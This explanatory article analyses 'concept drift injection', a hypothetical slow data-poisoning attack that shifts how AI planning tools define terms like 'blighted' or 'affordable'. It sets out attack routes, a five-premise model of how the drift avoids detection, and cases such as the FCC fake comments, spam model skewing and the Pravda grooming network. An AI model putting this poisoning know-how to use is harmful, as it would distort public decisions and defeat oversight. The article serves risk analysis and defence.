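# Concept drift injection: slow attacks on AI systems used in public planning and decision-making

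## AI in public planning, and how its concepts can drift

Concept drift injection is a hypothetical attack on AI systems that work from examples. Over months or years, an attacker supplies slightly misleading examples, none of which looks wrong on its own, and gradually shifts the system's definition of a term such as "blighted", "affordable" or "in need" to the one the attacker wants. There appears to be no documented case of such an attack on a planning system, so anyone judging the risk has to reason from how planning bodies use AI and from research on tampered data.

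Public planning covers decisions about what people may build and where, which areas get investment, and who qualifies for housing or other help. Much of this work depends on vague terms. Two competent officers can disagree about whether the same row of houses is blighted. Blight is also a contested concept, which means that people reasonably disagree about what it is. Software that sorts cases under such a term must still set a boundary, and that boundary is its working definition, even if it differs from the written policy. A borderline case is one close enough to the boundary for competent people to disagree about it.

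### Examples, training and retrieval

An example is a single case that a system works from, such as a planning application or a photograph of a house. Its label is the answer on record for that case, such as "approve" or "blighted". In training, a developer runs software that adjusts a model (the mathematical function that turns a case into an answer) until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The labels determine which houses the model classes as "blighted", so nobody has to write a definition.

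Choi (2025), in *AI-in-the-Loop Planning for Transportation Electrification*, used this process on a small scale to map which parts of the Austin area in Texas suit public chargers for electric cars. Choi first scored the land in a conventional way, from population density, traffic, income, race and other factors, then paired satellite images with the scores by hand to make 103 samples. Choi trained an image-generating model on 80% of them and kept the rest for testing, so about 82 samples determined what the model would treat as a suitable site. This was research, not a live council system, but it gives a sense of how few examples can define a concept.

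Public bodies have used trained scoring models on real people for at least a decade. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) interviewed 27 practitioners in five countries in late 2016, in fields including taxation, child protection and policing. One contractor working for a city police force had built a knife-crime risk score for gang members, narrowing 18,000 variables to eight. Veale and colleagues already saw a need for tools that help practitioners track concept drift in data they get from elsewhere.

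Trained models become outdated, so their owners retrain them on newer cases. An update cycle is one round of retraining or one refresh of a system's stored examples.

Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, reach a council already trained on billions of pieces of text, and the council may never train them further. It can steer them with a prompt, meaning written instructions that may include a few worked examples. It can also add retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents in a store and supplies them to the model when it answers. The model stays the same, but its answers depend on what is in the store. Someone who could add documents to the store could therefore bias the system without touching its training.

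### Planning tools in 2026

Consultations on local plans, the documents that set an area's planning policies, can bring in a lot of text. In *Development of AI for Public Engagement and Consultations*, Greater Cambridge Shared Planning reports more than 9,500 responses to one consultation. The service, which covers Cambridge and South Cambridgeshire, worked with the University of Liverpool on PlanAI, a tool that splits each response into comments, assigns the comments to policy areas such as affordable housing or climate change, and summarises the result by chapter, policy or site. In an early trial, PlanAI took 16 minutes to produce summaries that had taken officers 18.5 hours.

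Five more authorities have since tried PlanAI, and England's housing ministry, MHCLG, put the efficiency gain at around 90% in *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). Officers still check the output, and in Greenwich they found that the tool had filed some comments under the wrong policies and that overlapping policies made the task harder. PlanAI's working definition of a concept such as affordable housing takes effect at this filing step, because it determines whether a complaint about service charges is filed under that heading.

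Published accounts differ on how PlanAI got that definition. MHCLG, in *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), described a bespoke language model trained on 15 years of Cambridge's consultation data. Green, Lord and colleagues, who made the tool, write in *The use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning* that they used an existing OpenAI model rather than building their own. They "trained" the tool by running the code on 100,385 past representations (the formal name for consultation responses), comparing the results with the summaries published by human officers, and refining the tool based on the differences. The tool keeps nothing from the submissions it processes.

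The makers' account is more specific and probably the one to trust. If it is right, PlanAI is a prompted system that nobody retrains on incoming responses, so a slanted submission this year does not change the tool next year. Examples did shape the tool, though, because the developers tuned it against the old human summaries, and Green and colleagues say they will keep revising it in response to feedback.

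A second tool works on householder applications, such as those for loft conversions and extensions, which make up nearly 70% of the roughly 350,000 planning applications in England each year. The government announced it in June 2026 as a prototype called Augmented Planning Decisions (*AI tool to slash planning decision times*, 2026). The £8.2 million contract was with Google Cloud, Google DeepMind and the British company Faculty, and the test councils were Barnet, Camden and Dorset. By the end of October, what appears to be the same project, with the same councils, partners and contract sum, was called PlanAssist. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) reports that the tool cuts assessment time by up to 58%, which is Google DeepMind's own figure.

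The Spanish news site OKdiario, in *Un 58 % menos de tiempo*, reports that PlanAssist will expand from three authorities to 15 in a 12-month phase with real cases. According to the article, the system checks that the application is complete, compares the proposal with constraints such as tree protection orders and with local and national policy, looks for earlier objections from neighbours, and drafts a report with citations. An officer can edit the draft before deciding. The company says officers approved more than 70% of the reports without changes.

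PlanAssist draws on retrieved documents, some of which may amount to labelled examples, because a past application together with its outcome provides both a case and its answer. MHCLG says in *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) that it is working with the Planning Inspectorate, which hears planning appeals, on how the tool handles policy and precedent.

Extract, which has been free to every planning authority in England since June 2026, turns old maps and paper records into data. Computer Weekly reports that it uses two general-purpose models, Google's Gemini to read text and Meta's Segment Anything Model to analyse maps. Digital Land's *A note on the technology* describes an early test version in which council staff uploaded documents and could then refine, download or reject the output. Extract makes no decisions about planning applications, so its developers considered it exempt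 from the government's register of algorithmic tools. But in *Extract* (2025), MHCLG expected the resulting datasets to be used to train future planning tools. A conservation-area boundary that Extract misplaces today and an officer accepts could be a training example in 2028.

Similar tools are spreading outside England. Blacktown City Council in Sydney runs DAISY, an assistant that answers applicants' questions before they apply, and 15 other councils in New South Wales have received grants for AI planning tools under the same programme. *Blacktown Council deploys AI assistant for Development Applications* (IDM) reports that the council will keep refining DAISY using user feedback and improvements to its planning data. This might mean retraining the model, rewording its prompt or adding documents to its store, and how much users could influence the tool depends on which of these the council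 does.

The textbook target for this attack is a model that a council keeps retraining on new local labels. None of these four tools clearly fits that description, though the scoring systems that Veale and colleagues studied come closer. Planning may be moving in that direction too. A Cambridge research project, described in ai@cam's *Dr Jerry Chen*, will use a fine-tuned model (a general model given extra training on chosen examples) to sort councils' planning documents into ten policy domains.

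### Data poisoning, fast and slow

Data poisoning means deliberately placing misleading examples in the data a system learns from or retrieves. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) uses the term more broadly, to include tampering with finished models, and stresses that an attacker may be able to poison a system without breaking into anything, by leaving corrupted material where a future system is likely to collect it.

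Drift injection is data poisoning spread over time so that a system's working definition of a concept moves gradually in a chosen direction. It is slower than better-known episodes such as that of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot whose behaviour users rapidly changed through live conversation in 2016. Tay is one of the four main cases that Hershkovitz discusses, none of which involves planning. Of the other three, one covers both Wikipedia and a large image collection, another a Russian-linked network of websites, and the third a study of dosing models for the drug warfarin.

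Two other attacks are easy to confuse with drift injection. In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the data so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a hidden trigger, such as an odd phrase in a planning statement, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model and its data alone and disguises a single input, as when an applicant alters one proposal so that the software misreads it.

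Suppose a land buyer would profit if an AI system used in planning came to count ordinary wear and tear as "blighted". Successful drift injection would change the system's answer on every borderline house in the district, whereas a backdoor or a disguised input would change it only on the cases that carry the trigger or the disguise. Drift injection also leaves no trigger for an investigator to find.

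### Input drift and concept drift

Here x stands for the features of a case (such as a flat's rent, the state of its roof and its distance from a station), and y stands for its label. P(x) is the probability that a case has features x. P(y|x), read as "the probability of y given x", is the probability that a case with features x gets label y.

Input drift is a change over time in P(x), the distribution of inputs, while the labelling rule stays the same. For example, a council might receive many more applications for flats and fewer for conservatories after a new railway station opens, but a conservatory that was acceptable before the station opened is still acceptable.

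Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of a label y given an input x. Suppose a council counts a flat as affordable when its rent is at most 80% of the market rate, then lowers the ceiling to 70%. A flat at 75% no longer counts as affordable, though the flat hasn't changed. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) calls this "real" drift and calls input drift "virtual". Both can happen at once, and usually will in a growing city.

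Drift also varies in speed. Korycki and Krawczyk number cases in order of arrival, using the index j, and call the old joint distribution of features and labels D₀ and the new one D₁.

In sudden drift, all cases before time t come from D₀, and all cases from t onward come from D₁. For example, officers apply the council's 70% ceiling to every case from 1 April, the day it takes effect.

Incremental drift passes through stages in between. It starts at t₁ and ends at t₂, and during that stretch the distribution is a blend:

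p_j(x, y) = (1 − α_j) D₀(x, y) + α_j D₁(x, y), where α_j = (j − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

The weight α_j rises linearly from 0 to 1, so it is 0.25 a quarter of the way through. In planning terms, the council lowers its ceiling by one percentage point a year for ten years.

In gradual drift, some cases follow the old rule and others the new one, with no rule in between, and the old rule appears less and less often. For example, a team's officers might switch one at a time to new guidance on what counts as harm to a conservation area. Early on, one file in ten might follow the new guidance, rising to nine in ten two years later.

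The two slow kinds of drift are mathematically closer than their descriptions suggest. For gradual drift, Korycki and Krawczyk use a random number δ between 0 and 1 and apply the new rule whenever δ is no greater than α_j. If each case gets a new δ, with all values in that range equally likely, the chance of the new rule is exactly α_j, the same as its weight in the blend, so both formulas give the same odds for any one case.

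A sliding ceiling and two coexisting rules affect different flats at different times. If the ceiling slides from 80% to 70%, flats at 79% lose their status in the first year or two, while flats at 71% keep theirs almost to the end. If two rules operate side by side, every flat between 70% and 80% gets inconsistent treatment throughout. Attackers using drift injection try to slide the working definition gradually, because then only the cases nearest the line change sides at any given moment, and people already disagreed about those cases.

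P(y|x) could refer to the correct label or to the recorded one, and textbook treatments of drift can usually ignore the difference. In ordinary concept drift, something in the world changes. For example, a council adopts a new policy, so the right answer for a given flat changes and the records follow. In injected drift, only the recorded examples change, while the right answer stays the same. If y* is the correct label and y is the recorded one, ordinary drift changes P(y*|x) and P(y|x) together, while an attack changes only P(y|x).

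A system that learns from records has access only to the recorded label y, not the true label y*. Korycki and Krawczyk pointed out in 2020 that existing drift detectors treated all drift as a genuine change at the source and could not distinguish injected changes from real ones. They also noted that an attack can make a system adapt to a change that never happened or slow its adaptation to one that did. Someone can check a factual label, such as whether a protected tree is still standing, by visiting the site, but a label such as "blighted" may have no agreed y* to check against.

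### The argument in five premises

The case for worrying about drift injection comes down to five claims.

1. Examples fix the working definition. Where a system draws the line around "blighted" or "in need" depends on the cases it trains on, sees in its prompt or retrieves, and the wording of the policy does not override them.
2. Outsiders can supply some of those examples. Applicants, residents, contractors and others who do not run the system can get cases or labels into it through ordinary channels.
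3. Small biases add up. Contributions that are each only slightly off, and each defensible taken singly, shift the line over many update cycles instead of washing out.
4. Monitoring stays silent. Accuracy figures, human reviewers and automatic drift detectors raise no alarm while the line moves.
5. What is seen can pass for legitimate change. If somebody does notice that the system now treats cases differently, a new policy or a changing neighbourhood offers a believable explanation.

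If all five premises hold for some system, an outsider could change what a public body in practice counts as blighted or affordable without any vote or published decision. Three of the premises are necessary, because the definition shifts only if examples determine it, outsiders can supply those examples, and small biases add up instead of canceling out. Of the other two, that the attack goes unnoticed and that the change has a believable explanation, only one needs to hold. An attack that sets off an alarm still succeeds if the staff who investigate conclude that the housing market has changed, and an attack doesn't need a cover story if nobody looks. A defender who relies on vigilance alone therefore has to both notice the change and reject the false explanation for it.

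## Contested concepts and the definition a model actually applies

The first premise is that examples determine a system's working definition of a term. This matters mainly for terms such as "blight", on which honest, competent people keep disagreeing. If everyone agreed where blight began, a biased label would be a plain mistake that a supervisor could correct. Philosophers have a well-known account of such contested terms.

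### Contested, vague and ambiguous terms

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, described concepts "the proper use of which inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". He illustrated them with an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. The game has no points and no official judges, and the champions are whichever team plays it best. One team bowls for speed and another for direction, and each team's supporters think theirs are the real champions. Bowling requires both speed and direction, so the supporters are disagreeing about how much each should count.

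Gallie set out five defining conditions for a contested concept. It is appraisive, meaning that it credits something with worth. What it credits has several parts, and people can reasonably rank those parts differently. The concept is also open, because new circumstances may unpredictably change what it applies to. Finally, its users know that others use it differently, and they defend their own use against those rival uses. Gallie added two conditions to distinguish a real contest from a confusion in which people use one word for two unrelated things. Every side must look back to an exemplar, an original that they all accept as genuine, and it must be plausible that their rivalry helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

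His real examples were art, democracy, the Christian life and social justice, which is the closest to planning. Social justice can mean that people get what they merit, or that everyone who cooperates gets the necessities of a worthwhile life. Two councils can both claim to rank housing applicants fairly if one ranks them by years of local work, which is closer to the first meaning, and the other by overcrowding, which is closer to the second.

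Ambiguity is a simpler problem, because an argument that rests on it ends once people realise that they mean different things. A word is ambiguous if it has several meanings, and "blight" has at least three. Gardeners use it for a potato disease. In English planning law it usually means the value that property loses because it lies in the path of a public scheme, such as a proposed road. American planners use it for run-down districts, which is the sense that matters here.

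A vague term has no sharp boundary. A roof can lose its tiles one at a time without the loss of any particular tile making the house dilapidated. A council can set a cutoff for the number of missing tiles, and few people will mind exactly which number it picks.

People can still disagree about a contested concept after dealing with its ambiguity and vagueness. For example, two people can agree that they are talking about run-down districts and that the council needs to draw a line, but disagree about whether a poor, lively street with bad plumbing counts as run-down. Gallie thought that contested concepts are also liable to be ambiguous at first, because users have different descriptions in mind, and that they stay vague, because one proper use is not a reliable guide to the next.

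Blight fits Gallie's account of essentially contested concepts imperfectly. People use the word to condemn, while his examples are terms of praise, though one could treat blight as the opposite of a sound neighbourhood. The nineteenth-century slum might serve as the exemplar. Blight probably fails his last condition, because it is hard to believe that arguing about it has helped to sustain or develop anything. But drift injection only requires reasonable disagreement about particular cases, and American courts have been hearing such disagreements about blight for decades.

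### How far "blight" has stretched

The US Constitution lets governments take private property for "public use" if they pay for it. In *Berman v. Parker* (1954), the Supreme Court considered a plan to clear and redevelop part of southwest Washington, D.C. Surveyors had found 64.3% of the dwellings there beyond repair, and 57.8% had outside toilets. Congress had defined substandard housing by listing faults such as dilapidation, overcrowding and poor sanitation, but left the city's commissioners to judge whether those faults harmed safety, health, morals or welfare.

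The owners of a department store in the area objected that their building was not a slum, but the Court unanimously ruled against them. It held that public welfare included how a place looks as well as how healthy it is, and that officials could plan for the area as a whole. This meant the government could take a sound building because of the blight around it.

State and local definitions of blight vary, and some are very loose. New York's Urban Development Corporation Act makes "substandard or insanitary area" interchangeable with a slum or a blighted, deteriorated or deteriorating area, then adds any area with a "blighting influence" on its surroundings, which makes the definition nearly circular. Norwood, Ohio, defined a "deteriorating area" using factors that included inadequate parking, faulty street arrangement and diversity of ownership. In *City of Norwood v. Horney* (2006), the Supreme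 Court of Ohio observed that these factors would describe almost any city, and held that the term was too vague to justify taking people's homes.

*Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) is the most famous of these cases, although nobody claimed that the houses were blighted. New London, a struggling city in Connecticut, wanted the land for a development next to a new Pfizer research centre. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that economic development was a public use. Under the federal Constitution, a city could therefore take homes without a finding of blight, so the ruling did not stretch the meaning of the term.

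The ruling was unpopular, and more than 40 states changed their laws in response. Many restricted takings for economic development but kept an exception for blighted property. Developers in those states could no longer rely on the promise of jobs and tax revenue. They needed officials to declare the property blighted, so a broad definition of blight became worth more money to them.

A wide reading benefits a buyer who wants a large site without bargaining with every owner on it. It can also benefit the city, which hopes for higher tax revenue and in many states may spend the expected increase on the project. Owners who want to stay prefer a narrow reading, because a wide one leaves them worse off even with compensation, and their tenants may get much less. Someone might therefore want to push the definition in either direction.

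### From a concept to a cut-off

Software cannot apply a concept until someone has turned it into quantities. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes this process using terms from the social sciences. A construct is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status or, in this case, blight. An operationalization is the procedure for inferring the construct from things people can observe. For blight, a planner might choose features such as the roof, the windows and how long the building has stood empty, combine them into a score, and set a cut-off, making an assumption with each choice.

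Jacobs and Wallach give an example from American health care of how much can depend on one such assumption. Hospitals wanted to offer extra support to the patients with the greatest care needs, and several risk models used the cost of care to measure need. Black patients had often received less care than equally ill white patients, so their costs were lower. In one model they discuss, only 18% of the patients selected for support were Black. The model could predict costs accurately and still apply a definition of need that tended to rank Black patients below equally ill white patients, which would be hard to defend openly.

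Jacobs and Wallach define construct validity as how meaningful and useful a measurement is, and divide it into seven aspects. The definitions below are shortened from theirs, with blight as the example.

| Aspect of validity | Question | Sign of trouble in a blight score |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A well-kept terrace scores worse than a derelict one |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Peeling paint counts but broken plumbing does not |
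| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same concept? | Scores bear no relation to housing inspections |
| Discriminant | Does it stay clear of other concepts? | Equally sound houses score lower in poorer streets |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that were not part of the measure? | Low-scoring houses need no more repairs than others |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded ideas about the concept? | Decay shows no link to years of neglect |
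| Consequential | What follows when people use it? | Owners stop making repairs because they expect demolition |

Jacobs and Wallach treat contestedness as part of content validity. They ask only that people who measure a concept state which understanding of it they used, because they find it impractical to make everyone agree on one first, as some research traditions require. A developer who trains a model on officers' labels can easily skip this step, because the labels already contain an understanding of blight that nobody has written down.

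A measurement should also be reliable, meaning that it gives the same result at different times if what it measures has not changed. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the criteria of validity and reliability to language models used as judges.

### Why borderline examples settle the line

In a hypothetical city, every parcel of land has a condition score from 0 (ruin) to 100 (sound), and a model treats parcels below 40 as blighted. The model learned this threshold from parcels that officers had already labelled.

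Suppose the officers labelled ten parcels, calling those with scores of 5, 12, 20, 31 and 38 "blighted" and those with scores of 42, 50, 65, 80 and 95 "sound". Any cut-off between 38 and 42 reproduces all ten labels, and a maximum-margin classifier, a common type of learning method, uses the midpoint, 40. If the developer deletes the parcel at 5, the cut-off stays at 40, but deleting the parcel at 38 instead lowers it to 36.5, midway between 31 and 42. If the officers had called the parcel at 42 "blighted" and labelled the other nine as before, the cut-off would be 46, midway between 42 and 50.

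Many models work with probabilities instead. In logistic regression, a standard method, the estimated probability that a parcel with score s is blighted is

p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(s − c)))

Here c is the cut-off, where the probability is exactly one half, and k controls how sharply the probability changes around it. During training, each example shifts c in proportion to p − y, the gap between the model's estimate and the label, where y is 1 for "blighted" and 0 for "sound". If c = 40 and k = 0.25, the model gives a ruin at 5 a probability of about 0.99984 and a parcel at 38 a probability of about 0.62. If both are labelled "blighted", the gaps are about 0.00016 and 0.38, so the borderline parcel shifts c more than 2,000 times as much as the ruin does.

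This holds only while the clear cases are labelled correctly. If someone labelled the ruin "sound", the gap would be almost 1, and that example would move the line more than any borderline one. But a photograph of the ruin would show that the label was wrong, whereas nobody can prove that a parcel at 42 is sound. Among labels that aren't visibly wrong, the ones on which competent people disagree therefore have the most effect on where the line falls.

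Real models use many features, so the boundary is a surface and not a single number, but the same reasoning applies near it. It also applies to retrieval. If a system looks up the past cases most similar to a parcel that scores 41, it will find others that score around 41 and will never retrieve the ruins.

### How much residents disagree

Researchers do not seem to have measured disagreement over blight in this way, but several teams have asked residents to judge related qualities from photographs of streets. In *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities*, Quintana, Gu and colleagues (2025) had 1,000 people in five countries compare 400 street images on ten qualities, such as how safe, beautiful or depressing each place looked. They tested whether scores differed by gender, age, income, education, and race and ethnicity.

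Groups within a country differed most often on "safe". Men and women differed on it across the whole sample, and people in the lowest income bracket differed from those better off in the two Californian cities. But Quintana and colleagues found no differences between demographic groups in Santiago or Singapore, and none anywhere on "boring" or "depressing". "Depressing" is probably the closest of the ten to "blighted", which is a reason not to assume that groups would disagree about blight as they do about safety. It is weaker evidence about disagreement between individuals, which can be wide even when group averages match.

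A smaller project in Montréal shows more of the reasons behind people's answers. For *Street review*, Mushkani and Koseki (2025) interviewed 28 residents about what makes a street work for them. Accessibility and safety accounted for 45.6% of the statements from people with impaired mobility but only 14.2% of those from young adults, who talked most about looks and maintenance. The residents are much like the supporters of Gallie's skittles teams, who agree on the parts of the game but rank them differently.

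Twelve of the residents then rated 60 points along 20 streets for inclusivity and three other qualities, on a scale from 1 to 4. Participants with impaired mobility rated inclusivity about 1.8 on average, compared with 2.3 among LGBTQ participants. The mobility group had only two people, so these averages illustrate a difference but cannot be used to estimate its size across the city.

Mushkani's (2026) doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI*, reports that residents agreed more on some visible qualities than on social ones such as inclusivity, and that small-group discussion brought them closer on some criteria without ending the disagreement. Sometimes there may be no answer to find. In a workshop described in *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026), 25 residents compared pairs of computer-generated street scenes and chose "neutral" in 52.4% of 2,100 comparisons. They did so more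 often when the images looked alike or when the criterion depended on something the image could not show.

All the Montréal work comes from one research programme, which recruited through community organisations to find people with different experiences. It is therefore good evidence that thoughtful people disagree about the same street, but a weak basis for estimating how often they do.

Mushkani and Koseki then trained a model on these judgments, which came from twelve residents and covered 20 streets. They attached the residents' scores for each of the 60 points to about 250 video frames from the same place, which gave 15,000 labelled images. To map inclusivity across Montréal, they applied the trained model to about 45,000 street images from around the city.

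The model's version of inclusivity also differed slightly from the residents' version. In the residents' ratings, inclusivity correlated about equally with accessibility (0.55) and aesthetics (0.54), where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. In the model's output, the figures were 0.51 and 0.64, so inclusivity was more closely tied to aesthetics. Part of the difference may come from comparing different sets of streets. Still, the model's working definition came from the labels and from what photographs can show, and it matched neither the residents' views nor any written definition.

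Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, calls the general problem ontological flattening, in which designers turn a disputed idea into a fixed category, treat the category as neutral, and give the people affected no good way to challenge it. He accepts that software must simplify, but objects to simplification that erases the disagreement and leaves nobody able to revise the result.

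### What a written policy leaves open

A planning lawyer might object that the policy defines the term and the examples only illustrate it, which is nearly right for some terms. If software checks arithmetically that a rent is no more than 80% of the market rate, slanted examples cannot make a flat at 85% count as affordable. Examples then have only a marginal effect, such as on which similar flats someone uses to work out the market rate.

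Blight is hard to define this way. The invented city could pass an ordinance that classifies every parcel scoring below 40 as blighted, but residents would then argue about why a house with a sagging porch scores 38 and not 42. If a model assigns the scores, it probably learned to do so from other examples. Defining blight in words instead of numbers has the same problem as in New York and Norwood, where the drafters explained one disputed term with several more.

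The policy text may affect a trained model only through the officers who label its training data. If they interpret the policy loosely, the model learns that loose interpretation, however strict the wording.

The lawyer's argument is stronger for a prompted language model, because the model does receive the text and its answers depend on it. A clear instruction to ignore cosmetic defects should prevent many bad answers. But the answers also depend on any examples in the prompt, any documents the software retrieves, and what the model learned in its original training.

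*Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025) gives some idea of how much a prompt leaves open. Mushkani showed 100 images of Montréal streets to seven vision-language models, gave them the same structured prompt with no worked examples, and compared their answers with those of 12 residents on 30 features and impressions. The models agreed with the residents more on visible properties than on subjective impressions.

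*Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026), which appears to use the same material, reports agreement scores between 0.16 and 0.31, so identical instructions did not produce identical answers. The scores are hard to interpret on their own because they combine questions with different numbers of possible answers. The models' answers tended to match people's answers most where people agreed with one another. On the disputed questions, where a definition would matter most, giving the models the same prompt did not make their answers match the residents'.

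When a contested concept is left undefined, a model often falls back on its prior, meaning the tendencies it has from earlier training. *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025) reports that such models carry non-neutral demographic assumptions into their judgments of safety. In *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, Mushkani notes that an image generator asked for a safe street may add police officers, which changes the meaning of safety for residents whom the police treat differently.

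Quintana and colleagues found a similar problem in a model that other researchers had trained on a worldwide collection of street ratings. The model's median scores for positive qualities such as "safe" and "beautiful" were 15% to 70% higher than those of their own participants. The ratings that determined the model's definitions of these qualities came from other people in other places.

A language model's prior also comes from examples, but there are billions of them, most have nothing to do with the local council, and a local land buyer has little chance of influencing them. If a planning tool runs on such a model, local examples can only settle what the prompt and the prior leave undecided. A council could estimate how much that is by giving the tool the same borderline application several times, with different past decisions in the store each time, and seeing how often the answer changes.

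## Who can supply the examples

Drift injection requires a way to get slanted examples into a system over several update cycles. Public bodies are unusually exposed in one respect, because the law often requires them to invite comments from anyone. An attacker can use this route only if the comments are later used to update the system.

Different people may supply an example's case and its label. A resident who writes a letter objecting to a block of flats supplies a case, which is the text the software processes. An officer or a developer supplies the label later, by filing the letter under a policy or recording the outcome. A user who marks an answer as wrong also supplies a label. False labels can change a working definition directly, whereas someone who controls only the cases mostly causes input drift.

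Residents' reports can prompt an official to label a house, or they can serve as the labels themselves. If a resident reports a derelict house and an inspector visits it, the inspector decides what goes on record. But an AI developer might use the number of complaints about a street as a stand-in for neglect, much as the American health models used cost as a stand-in for need. The residents would then be supplying the labels, and no officer would have looked at any of the houses.

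Planning systems take in examples by about eight routes.

| Route | Who can add to it | Usual checks | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' reports and complaints | Anyone, often without proof of identity | Site visits, merging of duplicates | The definition, if a model trains on reports; otherwise one inspection |
| Consultation submissions | Anyone, while the consultation is open | Officers read or sample them | Usually one plan or application |
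| Feedback on outputs | Officers, sometimes applicants and residents | Limits per user, review by the developer | The definition, if the developer retrains or rewrites the prompt in response |
| Contracted labelling | The contractor's staff | Second opinions, spot checks | The definition |
| Open datasets | Anyone with an account on a hosting site | Downloads, citations and other signs of reputation | The definition, if a developer trains on the data; one analysis, if an AI agent retrieves it |
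| Retrieved documents | Applicants, objectors, consultants, the council | Rules on what enters the store | Every answer that draws on the document |
| Vendor updates | The vendor, and distantly anyone whose text it collects | The vendor's filters, the council's own tests | The definition, for all the vendor's customers at once |
| Insiders | Staff and contractors with access | Access controls, second signatures | Either |

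### Fake comments and machine-written objections

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

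Fake comments came from both sides of the net neutrality debate. According to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), marketing firms working for large internet providers generated 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal and received more than $4 million, or about 50 cents each. The investigators found no evidence that the providers directly took part in the fraud or directly knew of it. One college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments against repeal, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The opening of the Attorney General's report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Fake Comments*, presents a comment submitted in the name of a man who had died seven years earlier.

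Those comments were mostly bulk text under borrowed or invented names. Language models can now write a different letter each time and cite the right policies in it. The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning* describes two British services that do this for planning objections. Objector charges £45 and PlanningObjection.com £99. Objector launched at the end of 2025, according to the surveyors' body RICS. The Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* says English councils have reported that they are starting to receive more AI-generated representations.

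The number of submissions on a single application can already be large. Peters, a journalist who covers local government, reports that an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to one scheme in Manchester. Longwall's *How AI is slowing down the planning system*, a commentator's newsletter, reports that one Midlands resident sent more than 500 emails about a housing application, all apparently machine-written, including a 160-page critique of the applicant's 35-page transport statement.

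Most of these letters probably come from real people with real objections, and whether organised residents are attackers at all is a separate question. In one plainly fraudulent case, the chief executive of a property company pleaded guilty to using AI to write objections to the London nightclub Heaven from neighbours who did not exist. Murray reports in *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don’t exist* that the court gave him a 12-month conditional discharge and ordered him to pay £85 plus a small surcharge. Murray calls the case the first of its kind, or at least the first to be caught.

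So outsiders can put false material into public consultations cheaply and in bulk. But each of these campaigns targeted a single decision, and none needed to change what a term means. Because PlanAI keeps nothing from the submissions it processes, ten thousand letters calling market-rate flats affordable would change its summary of one consultation but not how it files the next.

Even the distorted summary has limited influence. English planning officers should weigh the arguments in objections rather than count the letters, although councillors may well notice 1,588 of them. MHCLG reports that the councils that piloted PlanAI also concluded that it works best with professional oversight and clear processes. A local plan consultation lasts for weeks and happens every few years, so it poorly suits an attack that depends on small, regular contributions.

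### When the public writes the labels

Spam filters learn from the public. When someone marks an email as "not spam", the filter's owner can use that label for training. Bursztein (2018), who worked on preventing abuse at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam to Google as legitimate mail. Google counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein called this model skewing, because the spammers wanted to shift the learned boundary between good mail and bad.

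That is also the aim of drift injection, and the target was a system that retrains on outsiders' labels. Bursztein does not say whether the boundary moved, or how far. The attempts were big enough to stand out in Google's data, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone tries a slower version. They do show that outsiders will organise to mislabel examples when they have access and the reward is high enough. Money is not the only motive. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to try to lower its ranking. Bursztein advised developers to assume that people will abuse any feedback mechanism.

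An attacker who cannot change the labels may still do some damage. If the attacker sends junk mail full of ordinary words and recipients correctly mark it as spam, a simple filter can learn to associate those words with spam. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in the laboratory that an attacker with access to only 1% of the training messages could make a filter called SpamBayes useless. A planning model could go wrong in a similar way if officers labelled every case honestly but someone else had skewed the selection of cases.

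No planning tool described so far is known to retrain on labels from the public. DAISY in Sydney is perhaps the nearest, because the council has plans for user feedback. Citizen science projects, in which volunteers collect and label data for researchers, are a closer match. *Grand Challenges for the Convergence of Computational and Citizen Science Research* (Fortson, Shanley and colleagues, 2026) lists data poisoning among the growing risks for citizen science platforms. A council that asked residents to photograph empty homes and grade their condition would run the same risk, especially if it let anyone join.

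### The Pravda dispute

A council that buys a general-purpose language model also depends indirectly on text from the open web. Researchers have argued at length about one attempt to exploit this, the Pravda network. This group of pro-Kremlin websites published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more for software to collect than for people to read.

*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports on an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. The audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network was succeeding in what others have called LLM grooming, or publishing material in the hope that language models will absorb or retrieve it.

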